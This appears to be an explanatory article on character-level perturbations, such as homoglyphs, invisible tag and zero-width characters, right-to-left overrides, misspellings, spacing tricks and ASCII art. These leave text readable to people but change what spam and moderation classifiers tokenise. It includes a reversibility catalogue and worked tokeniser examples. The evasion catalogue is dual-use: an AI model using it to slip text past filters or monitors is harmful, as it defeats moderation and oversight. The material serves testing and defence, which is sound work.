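# Typographic and spacing changes that people can read and language models misread

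## Why a reader and a model can receive different text

A text classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam". People read text as shapes on a screen, while a classifier works on numbers that a computer derives from the stored text. A small change to the text can leave it readable but alter those numbers a good deal. Examples include writing "r3fund" for "refund", putting a space in the middle of the word, and replacing its Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

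Typographic and spacing changes, including accidental ones, matter to anyone who relies on a classifier's labels. Testing for them starts with knowing what text the reader and the model each receive. The message "Claim your refund today" can illustrate this.

### From stored text to the reader

A computer stores the message as a row of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. People write a code point as "U+" followed by the number in base 16. Capital "C" is U+0043, "a" is U+0061 and the space is U+0020. The message takes 23 code points, three of them spaces.

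The shapes of characters come from a font, not from these numbers. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a font as a collection of glyphs. A glyph is the shape that appears on screen for one code point, or sometimes for several, as when a font joins "f" and "i" into a single form. In a process called rendering, software turns stored text into an image by choosing the glyphs, laying them out in lines and drawing them. The same 23 code points can therefore look different on two devices, and if a font has no glyph for a character, the reader often sees an empty rectangle.

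### From stored text to a label

The text sent to the classifier starts as the same code points, and the first step is usually normalisation, which rewrites it in a standard form. How much changes depends on the model. In *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, a lesson in the AI company Hugging Face's online course, the normaliser for one version of BERT (a Google language model from 2018) turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". The same normaliser would lowercase the example message to "claim your refund today".

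Next, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, units that the model receives as numbers. Many tokenisers first split the text at spaces or punctuation, then split it more finely. The rules for this first split also differ. BERT's tokeniser discards a doubled space, while the one for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, keeps it.

A subword tokeniser gives common words a token each and builds rarer ones from parts. A tokeniser limited to whole words would need an enormous vocabulary and still couldn't cover every word, while one that split text into letters would turn every message into a very long sequence. The tokeniser's vocabulary comes from patterns in a large body of text. Of the three main algorithms, BPE and WordPiece start with small units and repeatedly merge pairs of them, with BPE always merging the most common pair, while Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes entries.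 *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that a larger vocabulary generally means fewer tokens for the same text. If "refund" has its own token, that is because its ordinary spelling appeared often in the text used to build the vocabulary, which "R3fund" did not.

The classifier computes a score from the tokens. For a spam filter, this might be the estimated probability of spam, from 0 to 1. Somebody then has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the filter labels an email as spam. Google's machine learning course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does with a threshold of 0.95. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter labels as spam, perhaps a real refund notice from a shop. A false negative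 is a spam email that reaches the inbox. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives.

A change in score changes the filter's decision only if the score crosses the threshold. If an altered character lowers a spam message's score from 0.99 to 0.96, the filter still catches it whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.95. If the score drops further to 0.94, the message gets through at a threshold of 0.95 but is still caught at 0.5.

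### What gets lost on the way

If the sender highlights "refund" in yellow, a reader will see the highlight, but the model may not receive it. The Unicode Consortium distinguishes plain text, which is only a sequence of code points, from rich text, which adds information such as fonts and colour. The highlight is part of that added information, so software that extracts the plain text before classification discards it, and the model receives the same input as it would for the message without highlighting.

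Whether a model receives formatting depends on the system around it. If that system passes on the raw code of a web page, the formatting instructions reach the tokeniser as text. In some chat programs, people make a word bold by typing asterisks around it, and the model can receive these because they are ordinary characters. A model that works from screenshots also receives the colour of the text.

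When a Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) replaces the Latin "e" (U+0065) in "refund", the reader sees the same word in many fonts because they draw the two letters alike. Lowercasing and stripping accents leave the Cyrillic letter in place, so the tokeniser doesn't find the code points that make up "refund" and has to use other tokens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character replacements with the deletion of whole words at the same rate, and found that the replacements disturbed the sequence of tokens four to ten times as much. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, whereas changing a letter makes the tokeniser split the surrounding word again.

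Sometimes a reader sees an alteration that the model never receives. "Réfund" looks wrong to anyone who knows English, but the BERT normaliser described above would remove the accent, leaving the usual word. Another model's tokeniser might keep it. A claim that an alteration "fools language models" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which model is meant and how the text was processed beforehand.

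### Changes people miss and changes they read through

Readers may not notice some changes, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e", or a zero-width space between "re" and "fund", which is normally invisible. They can see that something is wrong with "r3fund", "r e f u n d" or "refnud", but still work out the word. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a study of software that listens for spoken keywords, replaced characters in its written keywords with both almost indistinguishable letters from other scripts and easily recognizable digits.

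What a tester has to check depends on whether the change is meant to be visible. If it is meant to be invisible, the tester mainly has to check how it displays, because another font may draw the foreign letter slightly too wide or show a rectangle where there should be nothing. A visible change makes the text harder to read, and the tester has to find out how much harder, which depends on the word, how many characters changed and who is reading. A character may be on a list of look-alikes and still be a visible change. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) includes a supposed look-alike for the digit 7 that looks quite different from a 7.

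### Who alters text

A lot of altered text is accidental. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models that read text as tokens with models that read it as images, notes that typing errors are common in what users write and can change how a model tokenises familiar words. Tao and colleagues also mention scanning software that misreads "rn" as "m". A filter that misreads "refnud" will do so whether a customer mistyped the word or a fraudster altered it on purpose.

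Spammers still deliberately make the text that an email filter receives differ from the text a person sees. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, September 2026) describes invisible characters that disguise words from these filters.

According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), some TikTok users worry that automated moderation will suppress posts containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead", so they use altered spellings such as "le$bean". This practice is usually called "algospeak". Some of its users may also want only certain people to understand them. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) stresses that these spellings grow out of a community and rely on shared context. Many people outside that community don't know that "yt" means "white", so the results of a legibility test would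 depend on who took it.

Some people want to keep their writing away from machines. *ExpShield* (2024) discusses methods for owners of web text who do not want companies to collect it and exploit it for language models. One method is to add zero-width characters, which do not change the visible page. *AIRRI* (2026) converts teachers' reading material into images with altered typography and layout, and aims to make them readable for students but hard for software to extract words from. The study with the odd-looking 7 also aimed to keep computer science problems readable for students but not for chatbots. However, popular language models recognised many of the substitute characters and restored the originals, even though the substitutes produced different tokens.

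### From disguised spam to the 2018 study

Email filters had this problem long before language models did. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) listed tricks found in spam, such as spaced-out words ("M O R T G A G E"), digits for letters ("M0RTG4GE") and stray accents. Other tricks relied on the web formatting inside an email. Spammers split a word with a comment that the mail program would not display, so the reader saw the whole word but a naive filter received two fragments. They also added white text on a white background, which gave the filter words that no reader would see.

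Graham-Cumming argued that such tricks exploit the difference between human and machine pattern matching. POPFile narrowed that difference by removing the hidden comments and joining letters separated by the same character, so that "M O R T G A G E" became "mortgage" before the filter classified it. By August 2006, Graham-Cumming (2006) had counted 55 distinct tricks in *SPUTR*.

Disguising "Viagra" as "V1agra" made the word stronger evidence of spam in a filter built by Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist. The filter was Bayesian, meaning that it learned from past mail how strongly each token points to spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that it gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998. Legitimate mail sometimes contains the drug's name but almost never the version with a digit, so once the filter had learned that version from spam, it treated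 it as almost certain evidence of spam. Graham added that the gap would be smaller for most people, since much of his own mail was about spam and mentioned the drug.

By contrast, the abstract of *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* states that people have little difficulty with disguised words, but most filters that look at content fail to recognise them. The two accounts can be reconciled because filters differ in how they handle new spellings. A fixed list of forbidden words misses every spelling that is not on it, and Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a press report of the 2003 talk, described "basic word-blocking software" as vulnerable. A filter that keeps learning from new spam can recognise a new spelling after seeing it a few times.

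In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in hate speech classifiers. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier research and altered the hateful messages in the test data, for example by adding a space inside words or removing all the spaces from a message. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful messages that a classifier catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the classifier caught no hateful messages.

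| Classifiers | Original text | Spaces added | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that use short runs of characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Five that use whole words | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.04 to 0.43 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The word-based classifiers replaced any word that wasn't in their training data with a single "unknown" marker. A message without spaces therefore became one marker, which carried no information about what the message said. Character-based classifiers were less affected because most short runs of letters stay the same when a space is added or removed. Retraining on examples with added spaces brought the word-based classifiers much of the way back to their original scores, but it barely helped with removed spaces.

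These figures are not a reliable guide to current models. A subword tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces that it knows, so the model still receives usable input, though perhaps not what it learned from. The study's more lasting weakness is that Gröndahl and colleagues tested only classifiers and no human readers. They relied on earlier psychological research for digits and jumbled letters. For missing spaces, they argued that readers could recover the message with some effort, which may well be right, though they granted that the text became markedly harder to read.

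A tester therefore has to show people the altered message as it will appear on their screens to find out whether they can still read it. The tester also has to run the model, with its usual normalisation and threshold, on the message before and after the alteration to find out whether the model's decision has changed.

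## Sorting the changes by what they alter

There are more than twenty ways to alter the word "refund" when testing a spam filter. They include replacing a letter with a digit ("r3fund"), putting spaces between the letters ("r e f u n d"), adding a single invisible character, and drawing the letters with rows of hash signs. Researchers have sorted these changes in several ways, usually to suit the system they were testing.

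### Earlier classifications

Some of the categories come from the study of typing errors. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests software for detecting machine-written text, uses four that it credits to a 1992 paper by Kukich: an extra letter, a missing letter, a wrong letter, and two letters in the wrong order. It credits the category of look-alike letters to a 2002 computer security paper by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher.

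Gröndahl and colleagues sorted changes by their effect on classifiers that work with whole words. Typing errors and digits substituted for letters change which word the classifier receives, while added or missing spaces also change where one word ends and the next begins. A separate category covers unrelated words added to a message. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) gives a finer list, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, keyboard slips, symbols inserted between letters, and phonetic spellings.

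The four classes in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) cover only changes that readers should not notice: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. In a reordering, control characters make the text display in a different order from the stored one. In a deletion, a control character such as backspace hides a letter that remains in the stored text. The paper found that even one such change could make a vulnerable language system noticeably less accurate. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) later applied the same classes to program code, and TextAttack, a Python library for testing text models, includes all four.

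*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) divides changes to text messages into perceptible and imperceptible ones. It counts "@" for "a" as perceptible and a Cyrillic "а" as imperceptible, although both replace a letter with a lookalike. The division helps a tester decide what to ask readers, but whether a change is perceptible can depend on the font. A change's effect on the stored text is the same in every font, so it is a steadier basis for a catalogue. The catalogue excludes synonyms and added words, which some of these studies also tested, because they change the wording of a message.

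For each kind of change, a tester also needs to know whether software can recover the original with a fixed rule, without guessing what the writer meant. Software can remove zero-width spaces by deleting every one, but to correct "refnud" it has to choose a word. Some rules restore "refund" but damage other text. For example, a rule that strips accents would change "résumé" to "resume". The descriptions of what a model receives assume that the system passes on the stored text unchanged.

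### Character identity

The word "refund" consists of the code points U+0072, U+0065, U+0066, U+0075, U+006E and U+0064. Any of them can be replaced with a character that readers will take for the same letter.

**Homoglyphs.** The second letter of "rеfund", from the earlier example, is a look-alike, the Cyrillic "е" (U+0435), so the model receives five Latin letters and one Cyrillic one. Other substitutes are less exact. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) studies how writers can hide their style from software that identifies authors. It replaces the "i" in one "this" with a dotless "ı" (U+0131), which an attentive reader could spot.

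The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a table that links each look-alike character to a standard counterpart. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. To compare two strings, software removes invisible characters, replaces the rest with their counterparts and checks whether the results match. The altered word becomes "refund", so the two strings match.

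The same table restores text badly. It turns "m" into "rn" because the two look alike in many fonts, so "Claim your refund today" becomes "Clairn your refund today". It also turns the digit 1 into a lowercase "l". The Unicode Consortium says that these results are not meant for display. A narrower rule that converts Cyrillic letters only inside otherwise Latin words would restore "refund" and leave Russian text unchanged.

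Few legitimate words contain both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a word that mixes them is suspicious. Software that checks each word for mixed alphabets would miss a word in which someone had replaced every letter. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which has a look-alike made entirely of Cyrillic letters. "Refund" is harder to disguise this way because Cyrillic has no close match for a lowercase "f".

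**Full-width letters.** East Asian typography has wide versions of the Latin letters that fill the same square space as a Chinese character. A reader sees "ｒｅｆｕｎｄ" (U+FF52, U+FF45, U+FF46, U+FF55, U+FF4E, U+FF44) as a stretched-out word, but the model receives six unfamiliar code points. Unicode records each of these letters as a variant of an ordinary one, so NFKC, a standard form of normalisation, converts the whole word back to "refund".

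**Enclosed letters.** The circled letters in "ⓡⓔⓕⓤⓝⓓ" (which starts with U+24E1) also have records that map them to ordinary letters, so NFKC restores the word. The white letters on dark circles in "🅡🅔🅕🅤🅝🅓" (which starts with U+1F161) have no such records, so NFKC leaves them unchanged. A reader has no reason to expect this difference. Digits are irregular in the same way, since NFKC converts "①" to "1" but leaves "❶" unchanged. Software needs its own list of replacements to recover the word from the dark circles.

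NFKC can also restore the wrong letter. By paultendo's count, NFKC and the look-alike table give different results for 31 characters. One is the long "ſ" (U+017F), an old form of "s" that looks much like an "f". Many readers would take "reſund" for "refund", and the look-alike table maps "ſ" to "f", but NFKC produces "resund".

**Digits and symbols for letters.** In "r3fund", the digit 3 (U+0033) replaces the "e". The digit is an ordinary character with its own meaning, so NFKC doesn't change it. A check for mixed alphabets doesn't flag it either, because digits don't belong to any particular alphabet.

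A rule that turns every 3 into an "e" would corrupt prices and dates. Even inside words, the same digit can stand for different letters. "C1aim" and "Cla1m" both mean "Claim", but the 1 stands for "l" in the first and "i" in the second. Software has to try each possible letter and check which makes a word.

**Accents.** The "é" in "Réfund" can be a single character (U+00E9) or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent (U+0301), a character that attaches to the one before it. The two versions of the word look the same, but the first has six code points and the second has seven. Normalisation can make them identical, and removing the accent then gives the ordinary spelling. However, removing accents also alters words such as "résumé" and loses distinctions between words in languages that use accents to tell them apart.

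Combining characters can also draw a line through every letter, as in "r̶e̶f̶u̶n̶d̶", where U+0336 follows each of the six letters. Writers can pile marks on one letter until it becomes hard to read. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing no more than four such marks in a row in the display name of an email address.

### Invisible insertions

These changes leave all six letters in place and add code points that normally draw nothing.

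**Zero-width characters.** A zero-width space (U+200B) between "re" and "fund" makes the word seven code points long in the model's input, though the reader still sees six letters. Writers of languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words, can use the character to mark where a line may break.

That purpose can make the character noticeable. If the word falls at the edge of the screen, "re" may appear on one line and "fund" on the next, with no hyphen. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* also warns that "zero width" isn't always literal, because software that spreads out a line to fill its width may add a little space there. The soft hyphen (U+00AD) is also usually hidden, but a hyphen appears if the line breaks at that point. A tester should therefore view the message at several widths.

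The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and zero-width joiner (U+200D) control whether neighbouring letters connect. If they are inserted into an English word such as "refund", software can delete them and recover the word exactly. In other languages, deleting them can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without one.

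Spelling checkers and search tools are supposed to ignore joiners and non-joiners in most languages. A language model has no such rule, so it receives them unless an earlier step removes them. A filter that deletes only formatting characters will miss the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), which is also invisible but which Unicode classes with accents.

**Tag characters.** Unicode contains an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Each invisible character's code point is the ordinary one plus a fixed amount, so the tag version of "r" (U+0072) is U+E0072. If the tag letters for "shop" follow the visible word "refund", the reader sees only "refund", but the model receives all ten code points. Software can delete the hidden letters or subtract the fixed amount to make them visible.

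Tag characters were originally meant to mark the language of a passage, a use that the Unicode Consortium now discourages. A few emoji still contain them, including the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. A rule that deletes every tag character turns those flags into a plain black flag.

**Variation selectors** are characters that request a particular form of the character before them. For instance, a zero followed by U+FE00 can appear with a short diagonal stroke. Only pairs on Unicode's lists have any effect, and none of those pairs includes a letter from "refund", so adding U+FE00 after the "e" changes the stored text but not the display. Deleting the selector restores the word, but deleting all variation selectors from a text may change how some emoji look.

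**Backspaces.** The stored text can contain "refunx" followed by a backspace (U+0008) and "d". A program that applies the backspace shows "refund", but others show the "x" or an empty rectangle, because Unicode leaves the meaning of most such control codes to each program. To recover "refund", a rule must delete both the backspace and the letter before it, since deleting only the backspace leaves "refunxd". Text copied from the screen may lack the hidden letter, so a tester should give the model the stored text.

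Invisible characters matter only if they reach the recipient. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending ten messages of each type from an Android phone to another Android phone and to an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard. The invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on both receiving phones. Other channels may behave differently, and Dilworth notes that some platforms block many invisible characters.

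### Spelling

Spelling changes use only ordinary letters. "Reffund" doubles a letter, "refnd" drops one, "refnud" swaps two, and "refubd" replaces the "n" with a "b", the key next to it. Readers can see all of these errors but may miss them when reading quickly. The model receives familiar code points in an unfamiliar sequence, so a filter that looks for strange characters doesn't catch them.

Studies differ in how far they alter a word. *Stumbling Blocks* makes at most one edit per word and, in one of its tests, mixes the kinds of error in the proportions found in real typing. Salman and colleagues never deleted a word's first letter or swapped its first or last. They also left links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged. One wrong character can break a link or misdirect a call, even if the message remains readable.

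Some of the changes in *From Hero to Zéroe* remove or reorder letters. Removing the vowels turns "refund" into "rfnd", and shuffling the inner letters can turn it into "rnufed". The original word isn't obvious from either version alone, but the rest of the message may make it clear, as in "Claim your rfnd today".

Software cannot undo these changes without guessing. A spelling checker would probably turn "refnud" into "refund", since few other words come close. It has more trouble when the error produces another real word. A checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will accept "toady" for "today" and "defund" for "refund". Repeated letters are a partial exception. English almost never has three identical letters in a row, so a rule can safely shorten "refunnnnd", but reducing every double letter to a single one would turn "coffee" into "cofe".

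### Spacing and punctuation

**Spaces inside words.** "Re fund" is "Refund" with one extra space (U+0020). A reader will probably join the two parts, but the model receives seven code points with an apparent word boundary. Software can't tell from the spelling alone whether the parts belong together, because "re" and "fund" are both real words and "re fund" might well appear in the subject line of an email about an investment fund.

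A space between every letter is easier to undo, because software can close up a run of single letters, as the spam filter POPFile did. If someone spaces out the whole message, wider gaps between words preserve the word boundaries. If every gap is a single space, joining the letters gives "Claimyourrefundtoday".

**Missing spaces.** "Claimyourrefundtoday" has 20 code points instead of 23. Readers have to work out where the words divide, and so does any software that tries to restore the spaces. Most people would read "Claim your refund today", but a program with an English dictionary could also split "refundtoday" into "re fund to day", so it has to estimate which division is more likely.

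**Unusual space characters.** Unicode has many spaces besides the one on the keyboard. A no-break space (U+00A0) between "your" and "refund" is as wide as an ordinary space but prevents a line break there. The reader sees nothing odd unless the line wraps in a strange place. The model receives the same number of code points, but one is different. NFKC replaces the no-break space with an ordinary space, as it does narrower and wider ones such as the thin space (U+2009) and the full-width space (U+3000).

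**Punctuation between letters.** In "r.e.f.u.n.d" or "r-e-f-u-n-d", five visible marks separate the letters. A rule can remove a repeated mark from a run of single letters, although it will also turn "U.S.A." into "USA". A single hyphen is less clear, because "re-fund" could be a disguised "refund" or mean "fund again".

### Emphasis

**Alternating capitals.** "rEfUnD" is "refund" with three letters capitalized. Capital and lowercase letters have separate code points, so the model receives a different sequence unless an earlier step converts the text to lowercase. That conversion recovers "refund" but loses the original capitals in the rest of the message, so "US" and "us" become identical, which may matter to a classifier.

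**Bold, colour and highlighting.** A web page can bold the word "refund" with `<b>refund</b>` or highlight it with `<mark>refund</mark>`. This code, called markup, surrounds the six letters without altering them, and extracting the plain text removes it. If the system passes the raw page to the model instead, the bold version has 13 code points, seven of them from the markup. Marking bold with asterisks, as in `**refund**`, adds four code points.

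Removing the markup restores the word, but some software replaces each tag with a space. If only the second half of a word is bold, as in `re<b>fund</b>`, the model then receives "re fund", and the change of emphasis has become a change of spacing.

Styling can also imitate other changes in this catalogue. A web page can display "refund" in capitals or with gaps between its letters while the stored text is lowercase and has no spaces. A tester can tell whether the capitals and gaps are in the text or only in its styling by checking the stored code points, but not by looking at a screenshot.

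**"Bold" made of different letters.** Many social media sites offer no button for bold text, so people paste in characters such as "𝐫𝐞𝐟𝐮𝐧𝐝". These look like bold letters but are separate mathematical symbols. The "r" is U+1D42B, for example, and the "d" is U+1D41D. Unicode includes them because mathematicians may use a plain H and a bold H for different quantities. *Symbols*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, advises against using them to style other text.

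W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, describes two ways to style a letter in mathematics on the web: choosing a separate Unicode character, or applying a setting called `mathvariant` to the ordinary letter. The results can look identical to a reader, but only choosing a separate character changes the letter's code point.

A tester can tell markup bold from mathematical bold letters by pasting the word into a plain text editor, where markup bold disappears but the mathematical letters keep their shape. Extracting plain text therefore removes ordinary bold but has no effect on "𝐫𝐞𝐟𝐮𝐧𝐝", which needs NFKC to turn it back into "refund". In a mathematical document, NFKC would erase the distinction between the two kinds of H. A check for mixed alphabets won't catch these letters, because Unicode doesn't assign them to an alphabet.

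Anyone reporting that a classifier "fails on bold text" should therefore specify which kind of bold they tested. If the system strips markup before classification, a good result with `<b>refund</b>` is little evidence that the classifier can handle "𝐫𝐞𝐟𝐮𝐧𝐝".

### Layout and reading order

**Line breaks.** A long line usually wraps at the edge of the screen without changing the stored text. Pressing Enter in the middle of "refund" adds a line break to the stored text (U+000A, or a different code on some systems). The reader sees "re" above "fund", and the model receives seven code points. Software can remove the break, but it has to decide whether to replace it with a space, as it should between "your" and "refund", or with nothing, as it should inside "refund".

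**Vertical and diagonal text.** Writing "refund" with one letter per line adds five line breaks, and a rule that joins single-letter lines recovers the word. Two words in neighbouring columns are harder to recover. A reader can read down "refund" and then "today", but the text is stored row by row as "rt", "eo", "fd", "ua", "ny", "d", so software has to recognise the columns before it can put the letters back in order.

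Each new line of a diagonal word starts with one more space than the one before, so writing "refund" diagonally adds 15 spaces to the five line breaks. Web pages normally reduce a run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, so the reader would see "r e f u n d" on one line.

**Words scattered through carrier text.** Carrier text is ordinary text placed around the words that matter. In the sentence "**Claim** a seat, bring **your** ticket and ask about a **refund** before **today** ends", a reader can pick out the four bold words. Every word uses ordinary letters and its usual spelling, so once software removes the markup, nothing in the text the model receives shows which words were bold.

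The letters of a word can also be scattered across a sentence. The first letters of "Read every form until noon, Daniel" spell "refund". Software can collect the first letters from any sentence, but nothing in this sentence shows that they matter, and many readers would miss them as well.

**Letters drawn from symbols.** People can build large letters out of small characters, a practice often called ASCII art. This is a capital "F":

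```
#####
#
###
#
#
```

In a font that gives every character the same width, the reader sees an "F". The model receives 11 hash signs and four line breaks, but no "F". In a whole word, the letters are also interleaved, because the stored text contains the top row of all six letters before the second row of any. No replacement table can recover the word. Software would have to draw the text and apply optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from an image, or use a model that can interpret the shape.

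**Right-to-left controls.** Unicode has control characters for text that mixes right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, with left-to-right ones. One of them, the right-to-left override (U+202E), makes the characters after it display in reverse until a second control (U+202C) ends the effect. If the letters "dnufer" are stored between these two controls, the reader sees "refund", but the model receives "dnufer" and the controls.

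Unicode publishes the exact rules for display order, so software can calculate the order the reader sees and store the letters that way. Deleting the controls without reordering the letters leaves "dnufer". The look-alike comparison described earlier therefore puts characters into display order before comparing them.

These controls do not always reach the reader. In phone tests by Salman and colleagues, the sender's messaging app corrupted the override while the message was being composed, so they left reordering out of their evaluation. The same character may work on a web page or in a document, so a tester has to check each channel separately.

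### The catalogue in one table

In the last column, "yes" means a fixed rule restores the altered word. If that rule can damage other text, the entry includes the risk.

| Change | Visible to the reader? | Effect on stored code points | Mechanically reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | Usually not | Replaces letters | Yes, with a suitable table; a broad one damages ordinary text |
| Full-width letters | Yes | Replaces letters | Yes |
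| Circled letters | Yes | Replaces letters | Yes, but dark circles need a special list |
| Mathematical "bold" letters | Yes | Replaces letters | Yes; can change the meaning of formulas |
| Digits or symbols for letters | Yes | Replaces letters | Only by guessing |
| Accents and other combining marks | Yes | Adds marks or replaces letters | Yes; damages words that need accents |
| Zero-width characters | Usually not | Adds characters | Yes; can damage Persian and some other languages |
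| Tag characters | No | Adds characters | Yes; breaks a few flag emoji |
| Variation selectors | Not on ordinary letters | Adds characters | Yes; can change how emoji look |
| Backspaces | Depends on the program | Adds a letter and a control | Yes, if the rule removes both |
| Doubled, dropped, swapped or wrong letters | Yes | Adds, removes, reorders or replaces letters | Only by guessing |
| One space inside a word | Yes | Adds a space | Only by guessing |
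| Spaces between all letters | Yes | Adds spaces | Usually, if word boundaries remain clear |
| Missing spaces | Yes | Removes spaces | Only by guessing |
| Unusual space characters | Often not | Replaces spaces | Yes, for most of them |
| Punctuation between letters | Yes | Adds punctuation | Usually; can damage abbreviations |
| Alternating capitals | Yes | Replaces some letters | Yes, for a lowercase word; loses other capitals |
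| Bold, colour or highlighting from styling | Yes | Leaves letters unchanged; may add markup | Yes |
| Line break inside a word | Yes | Adds a line break | Only by guessing |
| Vertical or diagonal text | Yes | Adds line breaks and sometimes spaces | Usually for one word; columns are harder |
| Words scattered through carrier text | Yes, if something marks them | Adds other words around them | Only while the marking survives |
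| Letters drawn from symbols | Yes | Replaces letters with symbols, spaces and line breaks | No; requires recognising the shapes |
| Right-to-left controls | Usually not | Reorders letters and adds controls | Yes, by calculating the display order |

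## Working out what a change does to tokens and representations

A model receives tokens, so a tester who knows how a change alters the stored code points still has to find out which tokens they become. One extra letter in "refund" may leave "fund" whole or split it, depending on the tokeniser. Tokenisers follow fixed rules, so a tester can work through a small example on paper.

### BPE by hand

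A BPE tokeniser has an ordered list of merges, which are pairs of pieces that it joins together. Real lists often run to tens of thousands of merges. This one has five:

1. r + e gives re
2. f + u gives fu
3. n + d gives nd
4. fu + nd gives fund
5. re + fund gives refund

As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*, the tokeniser breaks new text into its smallest units and then applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. For "refund", the stages are:

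r e f u n d → re f u n d → re fu n d → re fu nd → re fund → refund

The unaltered word "refund" becomes a single token. The last merge requires "re" and "fund" to be next to each other, and most alterations prevent this.

When "refund" is written as "ref und", the tokeniser splits the text at the space before it merges anything, so no merge can cross the gap. It turns "ref" into "re" and "f", and "und" into "u" and "nd", so the model receives four tokens, none of which is "fund". This count assumes that the tokeniser discards the space. One that keeps it would need a fifth token, unless it had a merge that joined the space to the next letter.

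In "reffund", the first four merges all apply, giving "re", "f" and "fund". The extra "f" blocks the fifth merge, so the word stays as three tokens.

A Cyrillic "е" may not be in the vocabulary. Many tokenisers handle unknown characters with byte fallback, which uses one token for each byte needed to store the character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes (D0 and B5 in base 16), so the word becomes four tokens. A zero-width space takes three bytes, so inserting one after "re" turns the word into five tokens.

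| Text | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| refund | refund | 1 |
| reffund | re, f, fund | 3 |
| r3fund | r, 3, fund | 3 |
| Refund, with a capital | R, e, fund | 3 |
| ref und | re, f, u, nd | 4 |
| rеfund, with a Cyrillic "е" | r, D0, B5, fund | 4 |
| refund, with a zero-width space after "re" | re, E2, 80, 8B, fund | 5 |
| refnud | re, f, n, u, d | 5 |

Swapping two letters does more damage here than replacing one with a digit, because the swap breaks up both "fu" and "nd". The capital letter matters too, unless the system lowercases the text first. Real tokenisers also treat capitals in ways that are hard to guess. For example, the tokeniser for Meta's language model Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The counts in this table hold only for these five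 merges, so a tester should run the model's own tokeniser on each altered word.

### The same word in WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece and Unigram can split "reffund" differently even with the same vocabulary. Suppose that vocabulary contains the pieces "reff", "ref", "fund", "u" and "nd".

WordPiece works from left to right and always takes the longest piece that fits. Both "ref" and "reff" match the start of "reffund", so it takes "reff". This uses up the "f" of "fund" and leaves "und". The vocabulary has neither "und" nor "un", so the tokeniser takes "u" and then "nd". The result is reff + u + nd.

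Unigram compares whole splits and chooses the one whose pieces have the highest combined probability. Each piece's probability is based on how common it was in the training text. Multiplying small probabilities is awkward, so programs add their logarithms instead. The logarithms are negative, so the most probable split is the one whose total is closest to zero.

| Piece | Log-probability |
|---|---|
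| reff | −12 |
| ref | −8 |
| fund | −7 |
| u | −6 |
| nd | −7 |

Only two splits are possible with these pieces:

- ref + fund: −8 − 7 = −15
- reff + u + nd: −12 − 6 − 7 = −25

Unigram picks ref + fund, which keeps "fund" as a token. A difference of 10 in natural-log probability makes that split about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that its alterations affected WordPiece and BPE classifiers but not Unigram ones. It also cites a different kind of edit that has fooled a Unigram model, so the choice of tokeniser alone does not guarantee that a classifier is safe.

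### Measuring the disturbance

Tokens per word is the simplest measure of how finely a tokeniser splits a text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) calls it the fragmentation rate. If each word of "claim your refund today" is one token, the rate is 1. Changing "refund" to "reffund" adds two tokens and raises the rate to 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

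Spacing changes make it harder to calculate tokens per word. "Claim your ref und today" has seven tokens, and a program that counts words by spaces would divide by five and report 1.4. That is lower than the rate for "reffund", even though the tokeniser cuts "ref und" into more pieces. Dividing by the four words of the original message gives 1.75, which is the fairer comparison.

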